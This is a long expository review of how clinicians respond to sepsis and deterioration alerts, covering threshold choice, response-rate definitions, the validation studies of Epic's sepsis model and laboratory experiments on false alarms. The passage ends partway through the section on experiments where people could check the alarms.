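# How clinicians' responses to sepsis and deterioration alerts change after deployment

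## How a risk score becomes an alert, and what counts as a response

Many hospitals run software that uses electronic records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis or sudden deterioration and sends a nurse or doctor an alert when the estimate crosses a threshold. Hospitals usually choose the threshold using accuracy figures calculated from past records, which don't show how staff would respond to alerts. Once the system is in use, its value depends on those responses, because an alert that a nurse closes unread does nothing for the patient. Some hospitals have found that staff ignored most alerts, while in others response rates held steady or rose. It is therefore unclear whether clinicians respond less the longer an alert system is in use, and how that would affect the accuracy figures used to choose the threshold.

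### Sepsis and deterioration

*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international treatment guideline, defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. It recommends starting antibiotics within an hour when a patient has septic shock (sepsis with failing circulation) or when sepsis is probable. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it allows up to three hours for a quick investigation. The evidence for these time limits is mostly observational, and the guideline panel rates its certainty as very low. Two randomized trials found no link between earlier treatment and lower mortality, though most of their patients did not have shock and the gap in timing between the groups was well under three hours. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics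 administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a cohort study of about 15,300 patients, the adjusted hazard of death in hospital was 18% lower for patients treated between one and two hours than for those who waited more than three hours. It was 15% lower for those treated within the first hour, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

No laboratory test can settle whether a patient has sepsis. Blood cultures are positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis, and organ failure can have other causes. Between 10% and 30% of the patients whom doctors start treating for sepsis turn out to have a noninfectious or nonbacterial condition. Prescott and colleagues so call sepsis a clinical diagnosis and grade it as definite, probable, possible or unlikely. A study that labels an alert "true" or "false" therefore relies on someone's judgement, or on a rule that researchers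 applied to the patient's record afterwards.

Deterioration alerts cover more conditions than sepsis alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* explains that early warning scores use mainly vital signs to predict transfer to intensive care or death within the next 12 to 48 hours, whatever the cause. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), the first to be widely used, adds up points for seven vital-sign measurements. Some newer scores use machine learning and also include laboratory results, demographics and existing illnesses.

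### From record to message

Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, define this kind of alert as a software-generated message triggered by a rule, an order, a documentation event or a predictive model. They distinguish it from a bedside monitor alarm, which goes off when a measurement is out of range or a sensor fails.

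Older sepsis alerts followed rules. At the community hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a pop-up appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. A predictive model produces a graded score instead, so someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. COMPOSER-LLM, the system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, calculates a sepsis score between 0 and 1 every hour after a patient enters the emergency department. It alerts the nurse if the score is above 0.75. Scores nearer 0.50 were often false alarms, so the developers added a check for scores between 0.50 and 0.75. A language model lists possible diagnoses, and the nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model also finds grounds to suspect a bacterial infection.

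In an invented example from such a department, a patient's score is 0.41 at two o'clock, and no alert appears. At three it is 0.58, but the language model ranks heart failure and a lung clot above any infection and leaves severe sepsis out of its top five, so there is still no alert. At four, after a new blood result, the score reaches 0.78. Ten minutes later, her nurse opens the chart to record a dose of painkiller and finds an alert window blocking the screen. The nurse can read it or close it. A nurse who reads it may examine the patient and then call a doctor, who may or may not agree and may or may not order cultures and antibiotics.

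Other hospitals deliver the score differently. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) reviewed deployed models and found five delivery methods: pop-ups that block the screen until someone acknowledges them, passive displays on a dashboard, worklists of high-risk patients, links that open a ready-made set of orders, and pages to a response team. The choice affects what researchers can count, because every blocking pop-up leaves a click in the log, while a doctor's glance at a dashboard may leave no record.

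### Choosing the threshold

Three figures describe how well a threshold separates sick patients from the rest. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of about 221,000 ambulance records in which NEWS2, the revised version of NEWS, had a sensitivity of 73.1%, a specificity of 81.6% and a PPV of 6.5% for sepsis. For 10,000 patients, those rates imply roughly these counts:

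| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 126 | 1,808 | 1,934 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 8,020 | 8,066 |
| Total | 172 | 9,828 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is 126 out of 172 (73%) and specificity is 8,020 out of 9,828 (82%), but PPV is only 126 out of 1,934 (6.5%), or about 14 false flags for every true one. PPV is low because only 172 of the 10,000 patients have sepsis, so even a modest error rate among the other 9,828 produces far more false flags than true ones. If one patient in ten had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 31%. A PPV measured in an emergency department is therefore a poor guide to the PPV on a surgical ward where sepsis is less common.

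Prescott and colleagues state that no screening tool for sepsis has both high sensitivity and high specificity, so a hospital has to trade one for the other. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 admitted patients develop sepsis, and that the software sends at most one alert per patient. At a high threshold, it flags 300 of the 500 along with 450 patients who do not have sepsis, for a total of 750 alerts and a PPV of 40%. At a lower threshold, it flags 400 of the 500 and 1,600 others, for a total of 2,000 alerts and a PPV of 20%. The lower threshold finds 100 more patients with sepsis but adds 1,150 false alerts, or 11.5 for each extra case. It would suit a hospital willing to accept 15 false alerts to catch one more case, but not one willing to accept only five.

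This reasoning holds only if staff respond to alerts at the same rate wherever the hospital sets the threshold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that they respond to 70% of true alerts at the high threshold and so reach 210 patients. If they still respond to 70% at the lower threshold, they reach 280, a gain of 70 patients. If the extra alerts lower the response rate to 50%, they reach only 200. System sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition who are both flagged and responded to, would then be 42% at the high threshold and 40% at the low one, so the lower threshold would help fewer people despite flagging more of them. Whether real clinicians behave this way is an empirical question, and outsiders often cannot begin the calculation because published accounts of deployed models often leave out the threshold, as Amusa and colleagues complain.

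### What studies count as a response

A response rate is the share of alerts that get whatever response a study has chosen to count. Studies may count alerts that someone opened, acknowledged with a click, evaluated by examining the patient, agreed with, or acted on with new orders. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on hospital AI, uses acknowledgement as its measure for one sepsis alert. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of primary care reminders, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it offered, even if they then changed their mind and closed it. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues counted an alert as overridden unless it led the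 doctor to cancel or change the prescription, even if the doctor read the warning and arranged extra blood tests.

A hospital's response rate can vary widely depending on what counts as a response, as an invented example shows. A hospital's software sends 100 sepsis alerts in a month, 20 of which are correct. Each alert is a pop-up that staff must acknowledge before they can continue, and they acknowledge 96. The other four patients leave before anyone opens their charts. Staff open the details of 70 alerts, and for 45, a nurse or doctor examines the patient within an hour. The doctor agrees that sepsis is likely in 18 cases and orders new treatment in 12, because the other six patients are already on antibiotics. The hospital could accurately report a response rate of 96% if it counts acknowledgments, or 12% if it counts orders for new treatment.

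The low agreement rate is not necessarily bad news. If 16 of the 18 alerts that doctors agreed with were among the 20 true ones, staff identified the sick patients well. Response rates also depend on whether they are calculated per alert or per patient. If the 100 alerts concerned only 40 patients, because the software sent repeat alerts, and staff examined 36 of those patients at least once, the evaluation rate is 45% per alert and 90% per patient. Two hospitals' response rates are comparable only if both counted the same act, over the same period, and in the same unit.

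### Three explanations for a falling response

Low response to alerts is usually called alert fatigue, a loosely defined term. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review of the related literature on alarms, found that a significant portion of papers did not properly define alarm fatigue, and that the available descriptions mixed sensory overload, desensitization, emotional strain and scepticism about the system. Ancker and colleagues distinguished two mechanisms. In overload, clinicians get more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and uninformative alerts add to it. In desensitization, repeated exposure to the same alert weakens clinicians' response to it.

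They classified uninformative alerts under overload. But probability matching, one mechanism they cite for these alerts, has more to do with learning than with load. People come to act on a signal about as often as it is correct, so staff who find that one alert in five is true would end up acting on about one in five, even on a shift with nothing else to do. This effect deserves a separate name, discounting, because we would expect it to change differently from overload when conditions change.

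| If the cause is | More alerts per shift, same PPV | More time since launch, same volume and PPV | Lower PPV, same volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Response falls at once | No trend | Response falls somewhat, since sorting takes longer |
| Desensitization | Response wears down faster | Steady fall after an early peak | No change |
| Discounting | No change | Response shifts while staff learn, then levels off | Response falls after a delay |

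The causes would also need different remedies. Overload should lift as soon as the number of alerts drops. Desensitization should ease if the hospital changes how the alert looks or retires it for a while. Changing how the alert looks should not reduce discounting, which would ease only if the alert improved and staff had time to notice. The same process can also increase trust, if clinicians start out suspicious and the alert proves better than they expected.

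Hospitals rarely change one condition at a time. In the threshold example above, lowering the threshold multiplied the number of alerts by 2.7 and halved their PPV, so overload and discounting would explain a later drop in response equally well. A decline in the months after launch could reflect desensitization, but it could also reflect clinicians still learning to discount the alerts.

PPV is also an imperfect guide to whether clinicians will discount alerts, because a true alert can still be useless. Clinicians in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts for patients whom the team was already evaluating for sepsis. Such alerts may well count as true in an accuracy table, but staff learn from them that the alert adds nothing. Response can also be low without fatigue. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing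 Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts.

### Correct overrides and the 49–96% figure

Overriding an alert means closing or dismissing it without doing what it suggests, which is often the right thing to do. With a PPV of 6.5%, a clinician with perfect judgement would decline to treat after more than nine alerts in ten. Van der Sijs and colleagues list good reasons for overriding a drug alert: the record is out of date, the patient has taken the combination before without trouble, or the benefit outweighs the risk. They also describe how an override can be a mistake, because the doctor does not read the alert, misunderstands it or picks the wrong option on the screen. A count of overrides does not separate the justified ones from the mistakes. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, researchers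 reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate.

A doctor can often judge a drug warning from the prescription and patient history on the screen, but judging a sepsis alert may require a visit to the bedside. If a nurse closes a sepsis alert unread and the patient turns out to be well, the nurse did not know that when closing it. A nurse who makes a habit of this will eventually miss a patient who is ill.

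Papers on all kinds of alerts quote the same range, 49–96%, for how often clinicians override them. The range comes from van der Sijs and colleagues, who searched the literature from 1980 to 2004 for studies of drug safety alerts, which warn doctors about interactions, allergies and doses as they prescribe. They found 17 papers, nine of which gave override rates. The range excludes warnings of serious overdose, which doctors overrode only about a quarter of the time. A later paper, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports a similarly high rate for drug-interaction alerts, with doctors at one hospital overriding 92% of 7,098.

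None of the nine studies behind the 49–96% range concerned a predictive model, but Amusa and colleagues cite it alongside the results of a deterioration alert without mentioning where it came from. A drug warning interrupts a decision that the doctor has just made, and the doctor overrides it by carrying on. A sepsis alert often goes to a nurse who had no decision pending and who is then expected to go and look at a patient. The range therefore does not estimate how often nurses fail to make that check.

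## What accuracy studies measure before alerts are switched on

Before a hospital switches on an alert, it can learn mostly about the model's accuracy. The Epic Sepsis Model is a useful example because several teams have tested each of its two versions. Epic Systems, an electronic records vendor, supplies it to hundreds of American hospitals. Its measured accuracy ranges from excellent to little better than chance, sometimes for the same model and the same patients, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers counted.

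### The first Epic model at Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They studied 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019, in which the model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

The model's AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.63. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 7, 5 and 2. The 8 is higher than all three of the other scores and the 4 is higher than only the 2, so the patient with sepsis scores higher in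 four of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's own documentation had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Michigan used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, and 843 of those involved sepsis. Sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%. Doctors had already given antibiotics by three hours after onset in all but 183 of the 843 cases, so about one in 38 flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis that doctors were not treating promptly.

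Epic disputed the result in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the configuration hypothetical and said that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. It argued that a threshold as low as 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false positives. It also said that the 183 patients might have been missed without the model.

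The complaint about the threshold does not apply to the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Raising the threshold would probably have improved the PPV, but the model already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at 6 and would have missed more. Epic's argument that the right threshold depends on who receives the alert was stronger. The 183 patients would have benefited only if staff were still reading the alerts after receiving dozens that were not useful.

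Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, said that Epic had trained the model on cases billed as sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened (University of Michigan IHPI, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. Michigan used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. For version 2, Epic switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition, which Epic said did not exist when it built the first model (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022).

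### Accuracy before treatment begins

A model can appear accurate by picking up what doctors have already done. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had started treating an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They calculated the accuracy figures three times at a threshold of 6, discarding more of the later scores each time. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment, because doctors often order these when they suspect sepsis.

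| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When all its scores were counted, the model flagged 79% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged only about a quarter of those patients before a clinician had ordered something, and alerts for the rest would have given the team no new information.

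Part of the drop occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. To gauge this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that its predictions also depended on the orders. The treatment cutoff is also strict. A lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of the sepsis cases, and a doctor who has ordered one may not yet have decided to treat, so an alert at that point could still help.

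### Two ways of counting at Tufts

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at the three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system around Boston, from mid-August to the end of October 2024. The model ran in silent mode, scoring live patients without showing clinicians the scores. The study covered 31,951 hospitalizations, including emergency department visits, and sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%). The researchers used the general version of the model, without retraining it on local patients, and set the threshold at 25, as Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

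The researchers then measured the score's accuracy in two ways. The per-patient count uses one score for each hospitalization. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it is the highest score of the whole stay. The per-prediction count starts two hours after admission and repeats every hour. Each time, it compares the highest score of the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

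| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Counting per patient and counting per prediction can give different PPVs, as two invented patients show. The first never develops sepsis but is over the threshold at five hourly checks during a two-day stay. The second develops sepsis 30 hours after arrival and is over the threshold at hours 5, 6, 27, 28 and 29. Counted per patient, there is one false alert and one true one, for a PPV of 50%. This count leaves out the second patient's false alerts at hours 5 and 6 because they fall outside the eight hours before onset. Counted per prediction, three of the ten positive checks are true, for a PPV of 30%.

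The per-prediction count is also a harder test because sepsis in the next eight hours, which followed only about 0.4% of the checks at Tufts, is much less common than sepsis at any time in a stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The PPV was 2–4% when a prediction counted as true only if sepsis followed within four hours. With the same scores and thresholds, it was 13–26% when sepsis at any later point in the stay was enough. Much of the gap between 14.5% and 4% at Tufts may therefore come from the time limit rather than from counting a patient repeatedly.

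Tuttle and colleagues also object that the per-patient AUC compares unlike periods. It covers eight hours for patients with sepsis and the entire stay for everyone else. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* that longer stays tend to produce higher peak scores by chance alone, since there are more scores to choose from. At Tufts, half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, which made the model look better by giving it little time to raise a false alert. On a ward where patients without sepsis stay for a week, the same method could make a model look worse than it is.

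The per-prediction count is closer to what a nurse experiences, because alerts reach her one at a time and she can't know whether the current score will be the highest of the stay. But the count can exceed the number of alerts she sees. If a score stays above 25 from noon to six, the count includes about eight positive checks, because each check looks back two hours, while many hospitals would show her one pop-up and mute the repeats. The per-patient figure suits other uses, such as listing patients to watch more closely for the rest of their stay.

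In the 2021 Michigan study, the PPV was 12%, so clinicians who evaluated each patient only at the first alert would see about eight patients for every case of sepsis. If they reevaluated patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would rise to 109, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports.

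### What muting did to the figures

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after staff have judged it false. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting all further alerts for a patient for eight hours after any alert, whether or not it was false. The per-prediction AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which they describe as essentially no better than chance.

The proposed explanation is that early false alerts suppress later, more useful ones. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at two in the afternoon and sepsis begins at midnight. The two o'clock alert is false by the eight-hour rule, because sepsis is ten hours away, and it blocks further alerts until ten at night. The model should flag this patient from four o'clock onward, but no alert can appear for the first six of those hours.

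In the paper's supplement, Tuttle and colleagues report that with muting, the sensitivity was 7%, the specificity was 99% and the PPV was still 4%. The AUC of 0.53 is the average of the sensitivity and specificity, as it always is when the signal is a plain yes or no. The alerts that did fire were thus about as accurate as they were without muting. Their PPV was also roughly ten times the rate at which sepsis followed a check, which alerts fired at random would not achieve. "No better than chance" is therefore a misleading description of the result, although muting sharply reduced the sensitivity.

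Some of the lost sensitivity comes from how misses are counted. A muted check counts as a miss if sepsis follows within eight hours, even if the alert that caused the muting was correct. Applied literally, this rule turns a correct alert five hours before onset into one hit followed by several misses. Those misses would be harmless if a nurse had acted on the first alert, but if she had closed it unread, muting would have removed another chance to warn her. The Tufts data can't separate these cases because no nurse saw the first alert.

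### More favorable tests of version 2

Other teams have reported better results for the same model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained it on Mass General Brigham's own patients, then ran it in silent mode on 198,494 encounters at the system's nine hospitals (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters, also with locally tuned models, but their hospitals were showing the alerts to staff. The PPVs in the table below are for thresholds that gave a sensitivity of about 60%, so they are roughly comparable.

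| | Alerts shown to staff | AUC per patient | PPV per patient | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 14.5% | 0.62 (8 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | No | 0.89 | 20% | 0.84 (8 hours) |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% | 0.75–0.85 (12 hours) |

Tuttle and colleagues also cite a study of 35,076 emergency department encounters that found a per-patient AUC of 0.90.

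The Tufts result stands out only in the last column. Local training may explain some of the difference, since Tufts used a version that was not trained locally, but the method of calculation may explain more. After the first two hours, between 1.7% and 2.9% of the Tufts predictions reached the threshold. With a PPV of 4%, that implies a sensitivity between 18% and 31% and a specificity of about 98%. Their average is between 0.58 and 0.64, so the 0.62 looks like another yes-or-no AUC, taken at a single threshold, whereas the other teams' figures use the full range of scores. If so, 0.62 and 0.84 measure different things, and the model's performance at Tufts was probably less far behind than the two numbers suggest.

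The high per-patient AUCs also partly reflect the mix of patients. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them low. The AUC fell from 0.89 overall to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Patient mix also makes it unfair to compare version 2's 0.86 at Tufts with version 1's 0.63 at Michigan, which came from hospitalized patients. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, version 2 performed better at every site, but version 1 reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement is therefore real but smaller than the comparison across studies suggests.

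Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues report no loss under the Sepsis-3 definition when they counted scores only up to the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but that test could hardly have shown a loss because they had dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics. When they stopped at the first lactate order, a more informative test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

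Results from the four health systems give some support to Epic's argument for local tuning. The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The 60% figure also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to exclude them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would have lowered the model's sensitivity there to about 42%.

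Like the Tufts study, the favorable studies found high rates of false alerts. Wong and colleagues found per-prediction PPVs of 3–5% even when they allowed 12 hours for sepsis to appear, which means 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which the per-patient PPV exceeded 50%. Nurses at any of these hospitals would therefore find most of their alerts false, regardless of the system's reported AUC.

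### Testing a model where nobody responds

Tufts and Mass General Brigham hid the scores from staff. The 2021 Michigan study came close to the same conditions by excluding hospitalizations eligible for live alerts, as Kamran and colleagues note. Kamran and colleagues included such hospitalizations, though Michigan paused its alerts during their study period, in 2020. Their AUC for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria was 0.62, almost identical to the 2021 study's 0.63.

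Testing a model before clinicians can respond to its alerts has advantages. Live alerts can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis, a bias that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their own results. A silent test avoids this bias, exposes no patient to an untried alert, and lets a hospital compare every possible threshold on the same set of scores before choosing one.

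A silent test can also show the workload staff would face. With one alert per patient, a threshold of 25 would have flagged about 4,500 hospitalizations at Tufts in 77 days. That is about 58 patients a day across the three hospitals, of whom eight or nine would develop sepsis within eight hours.

Silent data can't show what staff would do about those 58 patients. Version 2 flagged 62% of the sepsis cases at Tufts before onset, with a median of two hours' notice. If nurses and doctors had promptly examined nine in ten of the flagged patients, system sensitivity would have been 56%; if they had examined four in ten, it would have been 25%. The silent data fit both outcomes equally well, and they can't settle the choice between two thresholds because that also depends on how staff respond.

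Accuracy papers often predict how clinicians will react to alerts. Tuttle and colleagues write that 24 false alerts for each true one would probably be unsustainable and might lead clinicians to disengage. The 2021 Michigan study concluded that alerting on 18% of patients created a large burden of alert fatigue. Both inferences are reasonable, but the teams based them on alert counts and did not measure fatigue. Dutta and colleagues are more careful, warning that good statistics in a silent test do not necessarily mean that patients benefit.

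The inference could be wrong in either direction. Probability matching might lead nurses to act on only about one alert in 25. Or they might keep checking every patient, because a bedside check is quick and a missed case of sepsis can be fatal.

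## Laboratory experiments on warnings that are often false

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set an alarm's PPV and count how often people respond. Most of these experiments used students and simulated machinery. The experiments show that people ignore more alarms when the PPV is low, and suggest that people seldom ignore an alarm they can check unless they are busy with other work.

### When answering an alert pays

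Whether a nurse should answer an alert depends on its PPV and on the harm done by each of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a needless check does 1 unit of harm, ignoring a true alert does 9, and correct decisions do none. If the PPV is *p*, answering an alert does 1 − *p* units of harm on average and ignoring it does 9*p*. Answering does less harm when 1 − *p* is less than 9*p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + 9), which is 10%. In general, the break-even PPV is the harm from a needless check divided by the sum of the two harms.

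At Tufts, version 2 of Epic's model had a PPV of 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction. Its alerts therefore pass this test if a nurse checks each flagged patient once, but not if the nurse checks again at every alert.

This conclusion depends heavily on the made-up penalty of 9. Answering alerts is worthwhile if ignoring one true alert is worse than making all the needless checks that come with it, about 6 if counted per patient or 24 if counted per prediction. Ignoring a true alert often does no harm, because doctors may already be treating the patient for sepsis, as they were in nearly four in five of the flagged sepsis cases in the 2021 Michigan study. At that rate, an alert with a PPV of 4% would be worth answering only if a delay in treatment were at least about 110 times as bad as a needless check.

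Someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones should answer every alert if the PPV is above the break-even value and none if it is below.

### What people do when they cannot check

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported an early series of experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants received warnings of an electric shock, and Breznitz studied how false alarms affected their fear and their efforts to protect themselves. The experiments varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and the opportunity to take protective action. In one version, three successive warnings covered the three minutes before the shock, and participants could act at any point. Most of those who acted did so right after the first warning. Breznitz then put participants under time pressure to try to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on behavior.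 This distinction also applies in hospitals, where a nurse may no longer feel alarmed by a pop-up but still go to see the patient.

Later experiments varied the PPV directly. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings. Most responses were immediate when the PPV was 39% or higher, but responses became slow at 25%, the lowest level tested, according to a summary by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. A hospital that records only whether staff responded to an alert could miss this kind of delay.

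Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, examined whether people responded at all. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required coordination, and interrupted it with colored lights and cockpit alarm sounds. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, answering alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

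Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are true. A nurse who matched a PPV of 14.5% would answer only 14.5% of the true alerts. At Tufts, where version 2 flagged 62% of sepsis cases before onset, the combined sensitivity of the alert and the nurse would be about 9%. The table gives the total penalty for 100 alerts under each strategy, again assuming a penalty of 1 for a needless check and 9 for an ignored true alert.

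| PPV | Answer every alert | Answer none | Match the PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 86 | 131 | 124 |
| 4% | 96 | 36 | 38 |

In both rows, matching does worse than the better of the two simple strategies. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match anyway, even with money at stake and no pattern in the outcomes to exploit. Many of the matchers agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once someone described it to them, so explanation might change the habit. But that advice could backfire in a hospital. When the PPV is below 50%, each alert is more likely to be false than true, so a nurse who followed the advice without weighing the consequences of each error would ignore every alert.

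Manzey and colleagues found less matching than Bliss and colleagues did. They ran four experiments with a total of 256 students, who did mental arithmetic while supervising a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might hold a faulty product, and the students had five seconds to send each one for rework or let it pass. The researchers randomly assigned each student an alarm with a PPV of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. After a practice round, they told the students how accurate their alarm was. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the break-even PPV was 50%.

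In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, they were answering about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 10% and nearly all of them at 70% and 90%. The averages at the lower PPVs resembled matching, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarm had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some tended to answer more often than matching would predict, such as 66% of the time at a PPV of 50%. A hospital's average response rate can hide the same kind of split, since a rate of 15% could mean that every nurse answers a few alerts or that a few nurses answer all of theirs.

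This experiment also separates a low PPV from a high number of alarms, which usually occur together when a hospital lowers its threshold. The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones, and the researchers varied the PPV by changing the share of containers that were faulty. Those rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a PPV of 10% and 73 at a PPV of 90%. Students whose alarm had the lower PPV ignored more of its warnings even though they received fewer, which is good evidence that people can discount alarms without being overloaded by them.

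Some people discount uninformative warnings too little. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) found that participants only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, and kept responding to warnings with no informational value until the end of the experiment.

### When people can check

The students in the first experiment had to guess, but a nurse can usually open the chart or visit the patient. Manzey and colleagues therefore let students check the container in their other three experiments. Checking always gave the right answer but took time away from the arithmetic. Checking took longer in the third experiment, and the students had an additional task in the fourth.

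| Experiment | Students | Time per check | Other tasks | Most common response at a PPV of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Check |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignore |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check the alarms. In the second experiment, no student whose alarms had a PPV of 10% or 30% ignored nearly all of them, and only two ignored more than half in the second block. The researchers had expected students to stop checking an alarm that was wrong nine times in ten, but students seemed to treat a missed fault as worse than a false alarm, although both lost them the same number of points. At PPVs of 50% or less, this caution led them to complete about a fifth fewer arithmetic orders than the students who couldn't check.

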